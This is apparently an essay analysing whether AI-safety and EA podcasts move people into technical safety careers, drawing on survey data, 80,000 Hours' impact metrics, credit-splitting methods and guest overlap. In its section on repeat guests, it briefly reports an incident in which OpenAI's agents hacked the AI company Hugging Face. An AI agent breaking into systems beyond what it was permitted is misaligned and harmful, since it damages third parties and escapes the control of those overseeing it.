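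| Source | One main source each | Every source mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf itself | 22% | 29% |
| A friend | 5% | 21% |
| YouTube or a TED talk | 5% | 13% |
| Their own research, such as a web search | 2% | 13% |
| 80,000 Hours | 2% | 5% |

Both columns use the same answers from the teenagers. Friends are a minor source in one column and one of the largest in the other because many teenagers mentioned a friend alongside something else. The organiser thought podcasts mattered less to this group than to EA Survey respondents, but with only 63 people, such differences could easily be due to chance.

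#### What is on the list

The answers also depend on which alternatives people have in mind. Open Philanthropy asked its 217 respondents about their influences in several ways. One question asked them to think of anything since their teenage years that had increased their expected positive impact, and then to list the four most important things. Slightly over half of the 867 answers, such as a supportive family or a naturally altruistic temperament, had no clear connection to EA or related ideas.

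Respondents then rated 34 named organisations, pieces of content and discussion groups, and picked the three that had helped them most. When picking three, they gave organisations about 10 percentage points more of the credit than in the open question or the ratings, and Rose couldn't explain why.

Including conversations with particular people changed the results even more. When people could credit only items on the list, organisations received 60–70% of the credit and content such as books and blog posts received 20–30%. According to Rose, when one measure also included these conversations, they received about 30%, organisations about 40%, and content about 15%. A survey that asks about podcasts but not about friends, parents or colleagues will probably make podcasts look more important than they were.

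The table below gives the podcast figures from all of these surveys.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Share naming podcasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,912 people in EA, 2020 | Where they first heard of EA | About 7% |
| The part of that group who got involved in 2020 | Where they first heard of EA | 15.2% |
| More than 3,500 people in EA, 2022 | Where they first heard of EA | Roughly 6–7%, estimated from the shows named |
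| People in EA, 2024 | Where they first heard of EA | 8.3% of men, 4.4% of women |
| 217 invited people, mostly doing or considering longtermist work, 2020 | How they first learned of EA or related ideas | About 2% |
| People in EA, 2020 | Largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact | 20.6% for The 80,000 Hours Podcast alone |
| People in EA, 2024 | What was important to their getting involved | 22.4% of men, 18.3% of women |

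### Who hears about the survey

People are more likely to see a survey if they follow whoever promotes it. In 2020, a quarter of EA Survey respondents arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded these respondents, the share who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%. In 2024, the same exclusion lowered that share from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important from 59.2% to 53.2%.

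Rethink Priorities considers this an extreme over-correction, because people who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are also the most likely to read its newsletter and see the link. The right figures are presumably between the original and corrected ones. The ranking stays fairly similar either way, with 80,000 Hours still the most common answer to the question about important factors.

The audience of whoever promotes a survey can skew the results more when the survey is small. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers to the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety in early 2021. One of the organisers, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the responses that half had come from Robert Miles's audience. If the organisers had asked where people first heard of AI safety, a very large share would have named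 Miles. A podcast host who promoted the survey could have been overrepresented in the same way.

None of these surveys reaches many of the people who tried EA or AI safety and left. Someone who found a podcast off-putting is unlikely to answer a questionnaire about how it helped. Respondents also have to remember events from years ago, and a long interview with a famous host may be easier to recall than the friend's passing remark that led them to it. In Open Philanthropy's survey, personal contacts played some part in 36% of first encounters, but Rose treated them as the main source in about 26%. When a friend had only recommended something, Rose usually credited the thing recommended.

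### Evidence from technical AI safety

The most relevant evidence on podcasts and technical work comes from a survey Daniel Filan ran in the summer of 2022 to learn how useful people found his podcast AXRP and other resources on AI alignment. He asked many people to promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't realise he was behind it and flatter his show. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped a great deal with the design and promotion, so his sample probably leans towards EA too.

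Ninety-nine people rated the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Filan also multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who had used it, to measure total usefulness. Among people trying to move into a technical alignment career, The 80,000 Hours Podcast had the highest total, at 95, while AXRP scored 37.

The difference was almost entirely in how many of these newcomers had used each podcast. They gave the two nearly identical average ratings, 2.7 for The 80,000 Hours Podcast and 2.6 for AXRP. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 35 of them had used the first and 14 the second. They gave higher average ratings to activities they had to take part in, with 3.5 for both AI Safety Camp and a machine-learning bootcamp, 3.2 for an introductory course, and 3.1 for conversations with researchers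 at conferences.

People paid to do technical alignment research saw a bigger difference between the shows. On a scale where 3 meant a 60–80% chance of recommending a resource to someone trying to enter the field, The 80,000 Hours Podcast averaged about 3.1 and AXRP scored 1.9, or roughly an even chance. For recommendations to other professionals, AXRP scored 3.3, behind only conversations with researchers. Filan found this pattern a bit disappointing because he had hoped AXRP would help people new to a research direction.

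Only 30 respondents were paid for technical work, so the professional ratings are based on very few people. The survey also doesn't show how respondents discovered the field or whether a podcast changed their plans. Unlike the EA Surveys, though, it does show that people trying to enter technical AI safety were using podcasts and found them moderately to very useful.

#### What training programmes could add

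Training programmes' application forms would be a good source of further data, because applicants are moving towards safety work. It is unclear whether MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact or AI Safety Camp has ever counted podcasts separately. Asking applicants how they heard of the programme wouldn't be enough, because hearing of it is often the last step of a long process.

ARENA teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety in London, and 27 people took part in its September–October 2025 programme. It advertised through fairly narrow channels, including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack groups and its own mailing list, because it wanted applicants who already knew something about the field. A listener who found the job board through a podcast would probably name the job board when asked how they had heard of ARENA.

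A single cohort is also too small to measure a source as uncommon as podcasts. If 7% of ARENA's applicants had first heard of AI safety on a podcast, a cohort of 27 would include about two of them on average, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of including none. The programme selected from about 280 applications, so asking all applicants would give a much better estimate and show whether podcast listeners were more or less likely than others to get in.

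BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared applicants BlueDot had rated "strong yes" for its AI alignment course with other admitted applicants. Course facilitators later recommended 11% of the "strong yes" group and 5% of the others, but the two groups were about equally engaged (28% and 30%). The same method could compare people who came through podcasts with everyone else.

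The organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety events, have asked more direct questions but have not published the answers. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, they said they had surveyed 70 people in depth about the arguments for AI risk and, in effect, "what converted you". They offered to share the results privately.

The surveys above miss engineers and researchers with no connection to EA or to these programmes. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in a postdoctoral project and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. The share would surely be higher today, because those interviews took place before AI risk became a regular subject in the news. But only a few years ago, most of the researchers Gates spoke to could still have first heard of the field on a podcast, and none of the surveys was designed to find out how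 many did.

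## Tracing career changes to a podcast

80,000 Hours tries to count the careers it has changed as well as the people it has reached. In 2019 it adopted a test called the *criteria-based plan change*. Someone passes if they have taken a different job or graduate course and say there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without the organisation's programmes.

In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them passed the test. If each of their changes had a 30% chance of not happening without 80,000 Hours, the organisation caused about 80 of them (266 × 0.3). Since 30% is the minimum, the total would be higher if respondents judged their chances correctly. If the average were 60%, it would be about 160. These figures cover all the organisation's programmes and all the causes it recommends.

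Staff also read the responses to judge how much difference the organisation had made. They put 19 cases in a top group and 69 in a second, moderately impressive one. The other 178, two-thirds of the total, passed the test but made neither group.

The test can also count people who were already on their way into a field. In the notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours describes Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who was already committed to reducing existential risk when he applied for advice in 2017. He went on to a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. That answer would easily pass the 30% test. But without the advice, he would probably have been taking a less prestigious master's in New Zealand or still working in government there, with the same long-term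 aim. The advice may have improved his prospects a good deal, but it did not bring him into the field.

### Why the earlier counts were too high

People may also overestimate how much 80,000 Hours affected them. The organisation learned this from its previous system, which rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to how much good the staff expected it to do beyond what would have happened anyway. A rating of 100 typically meant someone had moved into a promising job in a priority field, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. Staff added up the ratings, so a few cases dominated the total. The total fell from 2,211 points in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, mainly because the organisation did not find another change worth 1,000.

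Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), followed up with some of the people who made the top career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

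80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes overestimating its effect on people's career changes as the most important mistake the organisation found out about in 2019. Five changes that it had rated at 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It had been especially over-optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change careers anyway.

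Many respondents to the 2022 survey had such ties. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the results, 61% had already heard of EA when they came across the organisation. If they overestimated its influence by the same factor of two, an answer of 30% would really mean 15%, and the 266 changes would include about 40 that would not otherwise have happened. Cotra checked a different group and method, so 40 is not a corrected figure, but the result depends a lot on how well people can imagine the career they would otherwise have had.

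#### Discounted impact-adjusted peak years

80,000 Hours replaced the points with two measures. It designed the first, criteria-based plan changes, to be quick to rate and to produce more agreement between raters. It used the second, *discounted impact-adjusted peak years*, for the few changes that it thought accounted for most of its impact, and investigated each of these in depth. This measure expresses a career change as extra years of work at the person's most productive, adjusted for how much good the work does, with later years counting for less.

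In a simplified, invented example, an engineer's move into safety research adds ten peak years, and there is a 30% chance that it would not have happened without the podcast, which gives three expected years. An assessor who thinks the job does half as much good as the benchmark would count 1.5. Another, who thinks the job mainly helps an AI company compete, might count zero or a negative number. Both would then apply the discount. The adjustment for impact can easily matter more than anything the engineer says about the podcast.

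In a 2023 discussion of the organisation's two-year review, the staff member who had been responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours called this the closest thing to a single reliable measure so far, but listed major problems with it:

- The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to put together.
- Raters often disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier ratings.
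- Most of the cases depend on answers that people gave directly to staff, who might not hear that their help made little difference.
- Outsiders can't check the case studies, because 80,000 Hours can't publish them.
- The measure captures only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and leaves out side effects on other people.

Staff had last analysed the case studies in 2020. The evaluator preferred to weigh several sources of evidence, including the EA Survey and Open Philanthropy's survey, instead of relying on one number.

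Donors also have trouble checking 80,000 Hours' impact. When someone asked how cost-effective its extra spending was, the organisation replied that it couldn't share much of its impact data because the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses. That is a good reason not to publish the data, but outsiders then have to rely on 80,000 Hours' judgement of its own work.

### The podcast's share

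The people who passed the 30% test most often named the website as the most important programme. More than a quarter of those who had discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 mentioned its 2017 career guide, even though the organisation had stopped prioritising it in 2019. Old podcast episodes could keep influencing people in the same way, but this does not show how many of the 266 changes to credit to the podcast.

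Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which 45% of respondents credited the podcast, does not show that the podcast accounted for 45% of the 80 changes, or 36. Respondents could name several programmes, so applying every programme's share to the 80 changes would give a total far above 80. They were also a different group from the people who made those changes.

The notes to the 2018 review by 80,000 Hours come closer to dividing credit among the causes of a career change, because they report the cause each person considered most significant.

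| Most significant cause | Changes rated 10, reported in 2018 | Changes rated 100, 2017–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading 80,000 Hours' online research | 21 | 2 |
| One-on-one advising | 12 | 5 |
| Talking to someone in the community | 2 | 4 |
| Speaking informally to staff | 1 | 1 |
| Attending an event | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tool or job board | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 13 |

The podcast doesn't have its own row. 80,000 Hours counted it as online content, so some listeners may have chosen "reading our online research" as the nearest answer. Personal contact mattered more for the changes rated 100, though only 13 people answered. The organisation said almost none of its most valuable changes had happened without some in-person contact with its staff or the wider community. If that still holds, a podcast will rarely produce such a change by itself.

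At the end of 2018, the podcast had only 15,000 subscribers, and people were just starting to mention it in 80,000 Hours' annual impact survey. The organisation said it would be surprised if so much listening didn't lead to more highly rated career changes in the coming years. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 doesn't show whether it did. The review reports 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through the job board in 2024, and 24 placements in which the organisation's lists of candidates for employers made some difference. For the podcast, it reports interviews, listening hours and subscribers. Someone who listened for a year and then found a job through the job board would be counted among the 142.

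#### Who answered the 2022 survey

80,000 Hours promoted the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast, and through social media and advertisements. It also emailed everyone it had advised, and people it already knew had changed their plans or found a job with its help. Team leads sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to find career changes, but it means that 266 out of 1,021 is not the rate at which ordinary users change careers.

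Podcast listeners are probably underrepresented in 80,000 Hours' impact survey. In 2019, the organization found that asking people on the podcast to complete the survey worked much less well than asking them in the newsletter, and that people who changed their plans were much more likely to respond if they subscribed to the newsletter. The survey could easily miss someone who heard an interview on Spotify and joined a safety team without giving 80,000 Hours an email address.

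The survey had technical problems too. A coding error hid 14 key questions from a significant part of the audience, so staff had to follow up by email. Another fault left very few answers to the question about how people first heard of 80,000 Hours.

#### Small effects on many people

A threshold of 30% also undercounts the impact of anything that has a small effect on many people. Suppose 1,000 listeners each had a 20% chance of moving into AI safety anyway, and a podcast raised this to 25%. Of the 250 who moved, 50 would have done so because of the podcast. But none of the 250 could know whether they were among the 50, so each could correctly say there was a 20% chance that they wouldn't have moved without it. All 250 would fall below the threshold, and the podcast would get no credit for the 50 moves it caused.

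An adviser who spends an hour on one person's plans is more likely than a podcast to have an effect above the threshold. The measure may therefore favour advising over the podcast even if everyone answers accurately.

#### The share in technical AI safety

The 266 career changes were spread across different problems, and it is unclear how many were in technical AI safety. In the survey, 59% of respondents considered AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, but many people don't work on the problem they consider most pressing.

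The organisation's own advice also affects the number of career changes it records. It recorded fewer moves into technical AI research in 2018, after raising the bar for recommending them. Early that year, some key people in the field had told it that researchers should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine-learning doctoral programmes. It later put the standard at the top ten in its career review. Even if the podcast had become more persuasive that year, advisers following the stricter standard would have sent fewer of its listeners into research.

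### The two-year delay

People take about two years on average to make an important career change after first hearing of 80,000 Hours, according to a member of its marketing team. In 2018, the biggest changes took longer. About a year passed between someone joining the newsletter and reporting any change of plan, and it took another two years on average for staff to rate a change at 100. People needed time to absorb the ideas and become convinced, and it could then easily take 6 to 24 months for them to follow through and for staff to find out.

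The two-year average may be too low because it includes only people who had already changed careers. It leaves out anyone who first heard of 80,000 Hours in 2019 but doesn't change careers until 2027.

With that average delay, someone who discovered the organisation through Neel Nanda's interview in September 2025 would change jobs around September 2027. The 2022 survey therefore mostly reflects people who discovered it in about 2020 or earlier, when the podcast covered many causes and had a third as many subscribers as in 2024. The survey cannot show whether the later move to AI and video has produced more safety researchers. If Paul Christiano is right about how fast AI will advance in 2027 and 2028, good evidence about the 2026 episodes may arrive too late to guide decisions.

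### Individual histories

Unlike a count of career changes, an individual history can show when a podcast helped and what else was going on. 80,000 Hours wrote up several people's careers in its 2018 notes, but it was describing its own successes, so it probably gave itself at least as much credit as those people would.

Habiba Islam's career change is the clearest case in which a podcast mattered. She attended the first 80,000 Hours presentation as an Oxford student in 2011 and talked to Will MacAskill afterwards. She then pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000, trained as a barrister, and became a consultant at PwC. In 2018, MacAskill and 80,000 Hours encouraged her to apply for an administrative job shared between two Oxford research institutes, one of which worked on existential risk. She talked more with 80,000 Hours and listened to its podcast, especially the episode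 with the philosopher Toby Ord, and then decided she would be happy to work on improving the long-run future.

The episode came seven years after her first contact, when she already had a particular job in mind. It seems to have helped her take the cause seriously and accept a role that other people had found for her. 80,000 Hours says she probably wouldn't have become involved in EA or considered such a job without its influence. This may well be true, but the claim covers the 2011 talk and the later encouragement as well as the episode, and the job was not technical.

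Zac Kenton moved towards technical AI safety, but his history includes no mention of a podcast. In 2016 he was a doctoral student in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London and planned to become an academic. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, got involved in the community, and decided to switch to AI safety. After his doctorate he worked as a data scientist with some colleagues who were also interested in AI safety. An adviser at 80,000 Hours introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, working with Yarin Gal.

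Kenton's case shows that many other influences can do what people might expect a podcast to do. A written guide introduced him to the ideas. The community and his colleagues presumably kept him interested, and an adviser helped him with the practical steps. Carina Prunkl, a philosopher of physics who moved into AI governance, followed a similar route through 80,000 Hours' written research and advising.

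An anonymous listener who had already heard and read a lot about AI safety gave the podcast more credit. The listener said that something in the show's interview with Christiano "really made the ideas click for me" and helped them understand the urgency of the risk. The interview evidently affected the listener's beliefs, but the comment doesn't mention a new job or course, so it would not count as a plan change.

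Trazzi reports that people at MATS and at safety organisations discovered the field through The Inside View, which is closer to evidence of a route from a podcast into technical work. However, this account is second-hand, and Trazzi doesn't describe what those people did between hearing their first episode and starting the job. Nanda, by contrast, attributes his own decision to his three internships.

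These histories make it plausible that podcasts sometimes bring people into the field, and they suggest that episodes more often help people who are already interested. They can't show how often either happens, because someone who heard many interviews and kept their old job would rarely be the subject of a case study. 80,000 Hours also looks for cases in which it made someone's career worse, but by the end of 2018 it had recorded only five and thought it had probably missed others.

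### Splitting the credit

80,000 Hours uses a hypothetical person, Sally, to illustrate a problem with counterfactual credit. One group spends 49 hours helping her change careers and another spends one hour. If she needed help from both, each group can claim full credit, because she would not have changed careers without it. But neither can claim any credit if help from either group alone would have been enough, because she would have changed careers even if one of them had not helped.

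The same thing can happen with a podcast. Imagine an engineer who moves into AI safety after four influences:

1. A podcast and a friend both tell her about the field.
2. A course teaches her enough to begin research.
3. A mentor supervises the project that gets her hired.

Suppose first that either the podcast or the friend would have been enough to interest her, but she needed both the course and the mentor. She would still have changed careers without the podcast, so its counterfactual credit is zero, and the same is true of the friend. The course and the mentor each get 100%, so the credit for one career change adds up to 200%.

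The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit so that the shares add up. Each influence's share is the fraction of the possible orders of arrival in which it completes the set she needed. With four influences, there are 24 possible orders. The podcast completes the set only if it arrives after both the course and the mentor but before the friend, which happens in 2 of them, so its share is 2/24, or about 8%.

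If the friend did nothing but recommend the episode, and the listener would never have found it otherwise, then she needed all four influences, and each is equally likely to arrive last.

| Influence | Either podcast or friend enough: counterfactual credit | Either enough: Shapley share | All four needed: counterfactual credit | All four needed: Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podcast | 0% | 8% | 100% | 25% |
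| Friend | 0% | 8% | 100% | 25% |
| Course | 100% | 42% | 100% | 25% |
| Mentor | 100% | 42% | 100% | 25% |
| Total | 200% | 100% | 400% | 100% |

The podcast's credit depends on whether the friend would have interested the engineer without it, which she may not know herself. If the friend would not have, the podcast gets all the credit instead of none by one method, and three times as much by the other. A survey that only asked what had been important to her would miss this difference, since she could reasonably name all four influences in both cases.

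Shapley shares help prevent several organisations from each claiming full credit for the same career change. They are less useful to a donor, who needs to know how many more people would change careers if a podcast had more money. 80,000 Hours said it had found major complications or drawbacks in every method of sharing credit it had considered, and it continued trying to estimate its counterfactual impact.

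### Studies that could isolate the effect

A useful form for asking training programme applicants about podcasts would distinguish where they first heard of AI safety from what made them apply now. It would also ask which episodes they remember and what they would probably have done without them. Programmes should collect the answers separately from the application, so that nobody names a respected show to impress the selectors. They could check two years later who had found AI safety work.

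This would still leave applicants guessing what career they would have had without the podcast. Follow-up interviews like Cotra's could improve the guesses, particularly if the interviewer had no connection to the podcast. The interviewer could ask whether the person had already been looking at courses, which friends worked in the field, and what other offers they had. Even 30 of these interviews with new safety researchers would probably reveal more about the podcast's role than another thousand answers to a question about important factors.

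A fellowship could also look for a jump in applications after an episode, either by comparing the week after a long interview with the weeks before it or by giving the podcast its own application link. But hosts often mention programmes just before a deadline, when applications would rise anyway, and people who come back months later may not use the link. These methods are best at detecting quick responses, which are a small part of a podcast's possible effect if career changes take two years.

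#### Randomly encouraging people to listen

A randomised study would deal with these problems best. Researchers can't control who listens to a podcast, but they can randomly choose whom to encourage. For example, an introductory course could send half of its applicants three recommended episodes and a reminder, then compare the two halves later.

Suppose 50% of the encouraged group listen, compared with 20% of the other group, who find the episodes on their own. Two years later, 5.6% of the encouraged group and 5% of the other group work in technical AI safety. The encouragement led an extra 30% of the group to listen. If it had no other effect, these extra listeners account for the whole difference of 0.6 percentage points, so listening raised their chance of entering the field by 2 percentage points (0.6 ÷ 0.3).

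The study would need about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 5.6% at the usual significance level. A single programme like ARENA, with about 280 applications, is far too small. 80,000 Hours' newsletter list is big enough, but the share of subscribers who enter technical safety work in any two years is surely far below 5%, which makes a small effect even harder to detect.

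Researchers could measure a more common outcome than a career change, such as applying for a course within six months. This would give an answer sooner and with fewer people, though some applicants will never finish the course or find a job. A study with about 1,100 people in each group could detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the share who apply.

The message could also encourage people to apply, even if they never play the episodes, because it suggests the programme is interested in them. The other group should therefore get an equally friendly message recommending an article on the same subject. The study would then measure how much better or worse a podcast is than an article, which is probably what someone choosing between the two wants to know.

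Friends may also share the episodes with people in the comparison group, which would make the podcast look less effective than it is. Researchers could reduce this by choosing whole university groups at random instead of individuals. But members of the same group tend to make similar choices, so the study would need even more people.

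## How podcasts concentrate influence in a few voices

People who discover AI safety through podcasts hear about it from whoever the hosts invite. If several hosts invite the same few people, those people's forecasts and favourite projects could spread through a whole intake of newcomers. Hosts would pick guests who talk well and are already known. Listeners would spend hours with these guests, begin to feel they know them, and adopt their opinions. Some of those listeners would later become guests themselves or start hiring. Guest lists are public, so it is easy to check whether hosts invite the same people, but it is much harder to check whether listeners adopt those guests' opinions and later pass them on.

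### How hosts choose guests

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2024 progress update, Patel said he spent two weeks preparing for each guest. He also wanted to reach "legendary minds" while they were still alive, and named the biographer Robert Caro, whom he interviewed in October 2026. At that rate, a host can prepare for about 26 guests a year, so it makes sense to choose people whose work they already admire and who can hold an audience for two hours.

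A researcher can be well known and speak fluently without being right. One who thinks slowly, or who is working in a second language, may have excellent judgement and still make a dull episode. Hosts don't publish the names of people they decided not to invite, so nobody can say how often they pass over such researchers.

Hosts also learn from each other. According to 80,000 Hours, Patel has listened to its show since college and got many of his topics from it. Spencer Greenberg, who has been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast four times, interviewed Patel in Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024).

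### Counting the repeat guests

One measure of the overlap is the share of AXRP guests who have also been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast. By February 2026, AXRP had released 58 episodes with 56 different guests. Thirteen of the 56 (23%) are also on 80,000 Hours' published guest list as of July 2026, which goes back to the show's launch in 2017. This measure counts every AXRP guest as part of the field, including a few who discussed other subjects, such as Tom Davidson on AI-enabled coups.

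| Employer at the latest AXRP interview | Base | Guests on both shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | San Francisco Bay Area | Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Daniel Ziegler |
| OpenAI | San Francisco Bay Area | Jan Leike, Richard Ngo |
| Alignment Research Center | San Francisco Bay Area | Paul Christiano |
| AI Impacts | San Francisco Bay Area | Katja Grace |
| CHAI | San Francisco Bay Area | Rohin Shah |
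| METR | San Francisco Bay Area | Beth Barnes |
| Open Philanthropy | San Francisco Bay Area | Ajeya Cotra |
| Forethought | Oxford | Tom Davidson |
| University of Toronto | Toronto | David Duvenaud |
| Independent | – | Neel Nanda |

Several have since moved, including Shah, Nanda and Cotra.

At least three of the 13, Christiano, Cotra and Greenblatt, have also been on Patel's show. The number may be higher, because this part of the count covers only Patel's episodes from November 2025 to early June 2026 and from mid-August to November 2026, plus his 2023 interview with Christiano. The 13 also exclude anyone who has never been on AXRP, such as Dario Amodei, who has been a guest on both 80,000 Hours and Patel's show.

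AXRP features a wide range of guests. Only four of its 56 guests have returned for a second episode, and 43 have never been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast. The bigger shows are more selective. The Dwarkesh Podcast released 11 episodes between 11 August and 13 November 2026, including Patel's own essays, and Greenblatt and Cotra were the only guests who had also been on AXRP. Both had been investigating the same incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who heard only Patel's show that autumn would have learned about technical safety research mostly from two people investigating that incident.

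The same guests also appear at live events. Jane Street, one of Patel's sponsors, announced a public debate for October 2026 on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Three of the four panellists (Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jaime Sevilla) had already been guests on AXRP or The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

### Feeling acquainted with a voice

A *parasocial relationship* is an audience member's sense of knowing a performer who doesn't know they exist. The social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956, writing about radio and television. Long podcasts seem well suited to producing it, since people listen alone, for hours, to conversations that sound private. Will MacAskill's sixth interview on The 80,000 Hours Podcast lasts 3 hours and 9 minutes. If the other five were about as long, someone who heard all six would have spent almost 19 hours listening to him.

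Studies of media audiences tend to find that people who feel closer to a host also trust the host more and say they are more willing to follow the host's recommendations. Many of these studies survey people only once, so they can't rule out that listeners grow attached to hosts they already agree with.

Advertisers seem confident that a host's personal endorsement changes what people buy. In an October 2026 advertisement, Patel told listeners of the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI assistant had found more than $5,000 of savings for his small team. But trying software is a much smaller decision than changing career. The large surveys of how people got into EA covered which sources mattered, but not how attached people felt to a host. It is plausible that this attachment moves people into safety work, but so far that is conjecture.

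### Whom people defer to

To *defer* is to adopt a view because someone you trust holds it, without checking the argument. Sam Clarke worried about how often people do this with AI timelines, their forecasts of when AI will become extremely capable. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he assumed that most people don't have time to form their own view. He asked them to name their source instead of just saying "median 2040", and linked to a short survey about whom they trusted.

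In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered the survey, naming the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked lower. Giving extra weight to first choices changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

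Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not even represent users of those two forums. The answers about independent judgement are also doubtful. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed a view of their own when they had mostly picked up beliefs from the people around them. They thought the forecasts of Cotra and Kokotajlo had influenced them heavily, although they would have given both less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

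Podcasts can't explain all of these reputations. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky had been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast before the survey, but Kokotajlo's interview came later, and Yudkowsky isn't on its guest list. Cotra was known largely for a long written report on timelines, which was the subject of her AXRP episode. The survey is decent evidence that deference was concentrated on a few people, but it had no question about where respondents had come across them, so it is not good evidence that podcasts were the reason.

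Researchers have complained about deference too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with people in the field, recorded between March 2023 and February 2024. Four interviewees thought many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner objected to the "hero worship" of figures such as Yudkowsky and Christiano. Filan, who was one of the 17, disliked hearing people ask for the community-approved way to get involved.

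Some guests also have power over who enters the field. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by September 2025, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. Newcomers who want him as a mentor, or who want a grant from a funder like Cotra's former employer, have a practical reason to find such people's opinions convincing. Nobody has measured whether this affects what newcomers believe.

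### Crowding into one kind of research

If thousands of people hear the same guest recommend a project, too many of them may choose it. The hundredth person to join a line of research usually adds less than the fifth, and the field also loses whatever that person would have done elsewhere.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' inner workings, was the most popular research direction in *Big Picture AI Safety*, with six people in favour and two against. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only robust way to rule out deception by an AI. But Cotra and Greenblatt wanted more people to work instead on black-box evaluations, which test how a model behaves without looking inside it. Cotra thought these tests could provide up to 85% of what the field needs, and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs that interpretability required.

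Well-informed people disagreed about whether the balance between interpretability and other safety research was right. Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, has been on two of the shows, but this doesn't show that podcasts caused any imbalance, since interpretability may attract people because they enjoy it or because good training material exists. Programmes such as MATS could test for an effect by comparing the subjects applicants chose before and after a popular episode.

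A podcast can also send people to a neglected subject. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours interviewed Max Harms of MIRI, who wants to train AI to be corrigible, meaning that it defers to its human operators and doesn't resist being changed or shut down. Other researchers have usually treated corrigibility as a limit on an AI's other goals, but Harms wants it to be the only goal. He said that a single researcher could build a benchmark for this, that nobody had, and that he was looking for collaborators. If the episode persuades five people to work on corrigibility, they will probably change that subject much more than five more people would change interpretability.

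### Forecasts that go wrong together

Hearing the same forecast from several guests should increase a listener's confidence only if the guests reached it independently. The timelines survey grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views seemed to rest on similar assumptions or arguments.

A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that a group of related ones is worth, if all are equally reliable:

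Independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of forecasters and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure), three forecasters would be worth 1.15 independent ones, and ten would be worth only 1.22. A listener who hears ten such guests agree will feel well informed but will know little more than after hearing the first.

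Repetition makes this concentration of influence worse. A forum user recalled talking in 2018 to more than a dozen people who expected AI to pass a certain threshold very soon. When he asked why, they said lots of smart people they trusted were saying so.

A host's opinion can shift too. In June 2025, Patel did not think AGI was imminent, and mentioned that some of his guests put it 20 years away and others two. In November 2026, he told listeners that he had changed his mind a great deal over three months, partly from debating people on and off the podcast. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He may well be right to have changed his mind, given how much AI had improved in the meantime. But many of his listeners have presumably changed theirs with him, because of the same few conversations.

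Old episodes can also keep outdated forecasts in circulation. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, he expected AI to automate AI research in 2027 and 2028. These are different milestones, so the forecasts don't necessarily conflict, but a student who finds only the older interview could plan for much slower AI progress this decade than Christiano now expects.

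There is some evidence that people in this community rely on the same forecasters, but it is unknown whether this has made their own forecasts worse. Deferring to Cotra could easily have been more accurate than making 91 separate guesses.

### The same few cities and employers

Of the 13 people who have been on both AXRP and The 80,000 Hours Podcast, ten worked for organisations based in the San Francisco Bay Area when they last appeared on AXRP. Three of the 13 are women. These numbers cover only the guests the two shows share, and AXRP has also interviewed people who work elsewhere, such as Daniel Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne. It is also hard to tell whether the Bay Area is overrepresented without knowing what share of the field's researchers work there.

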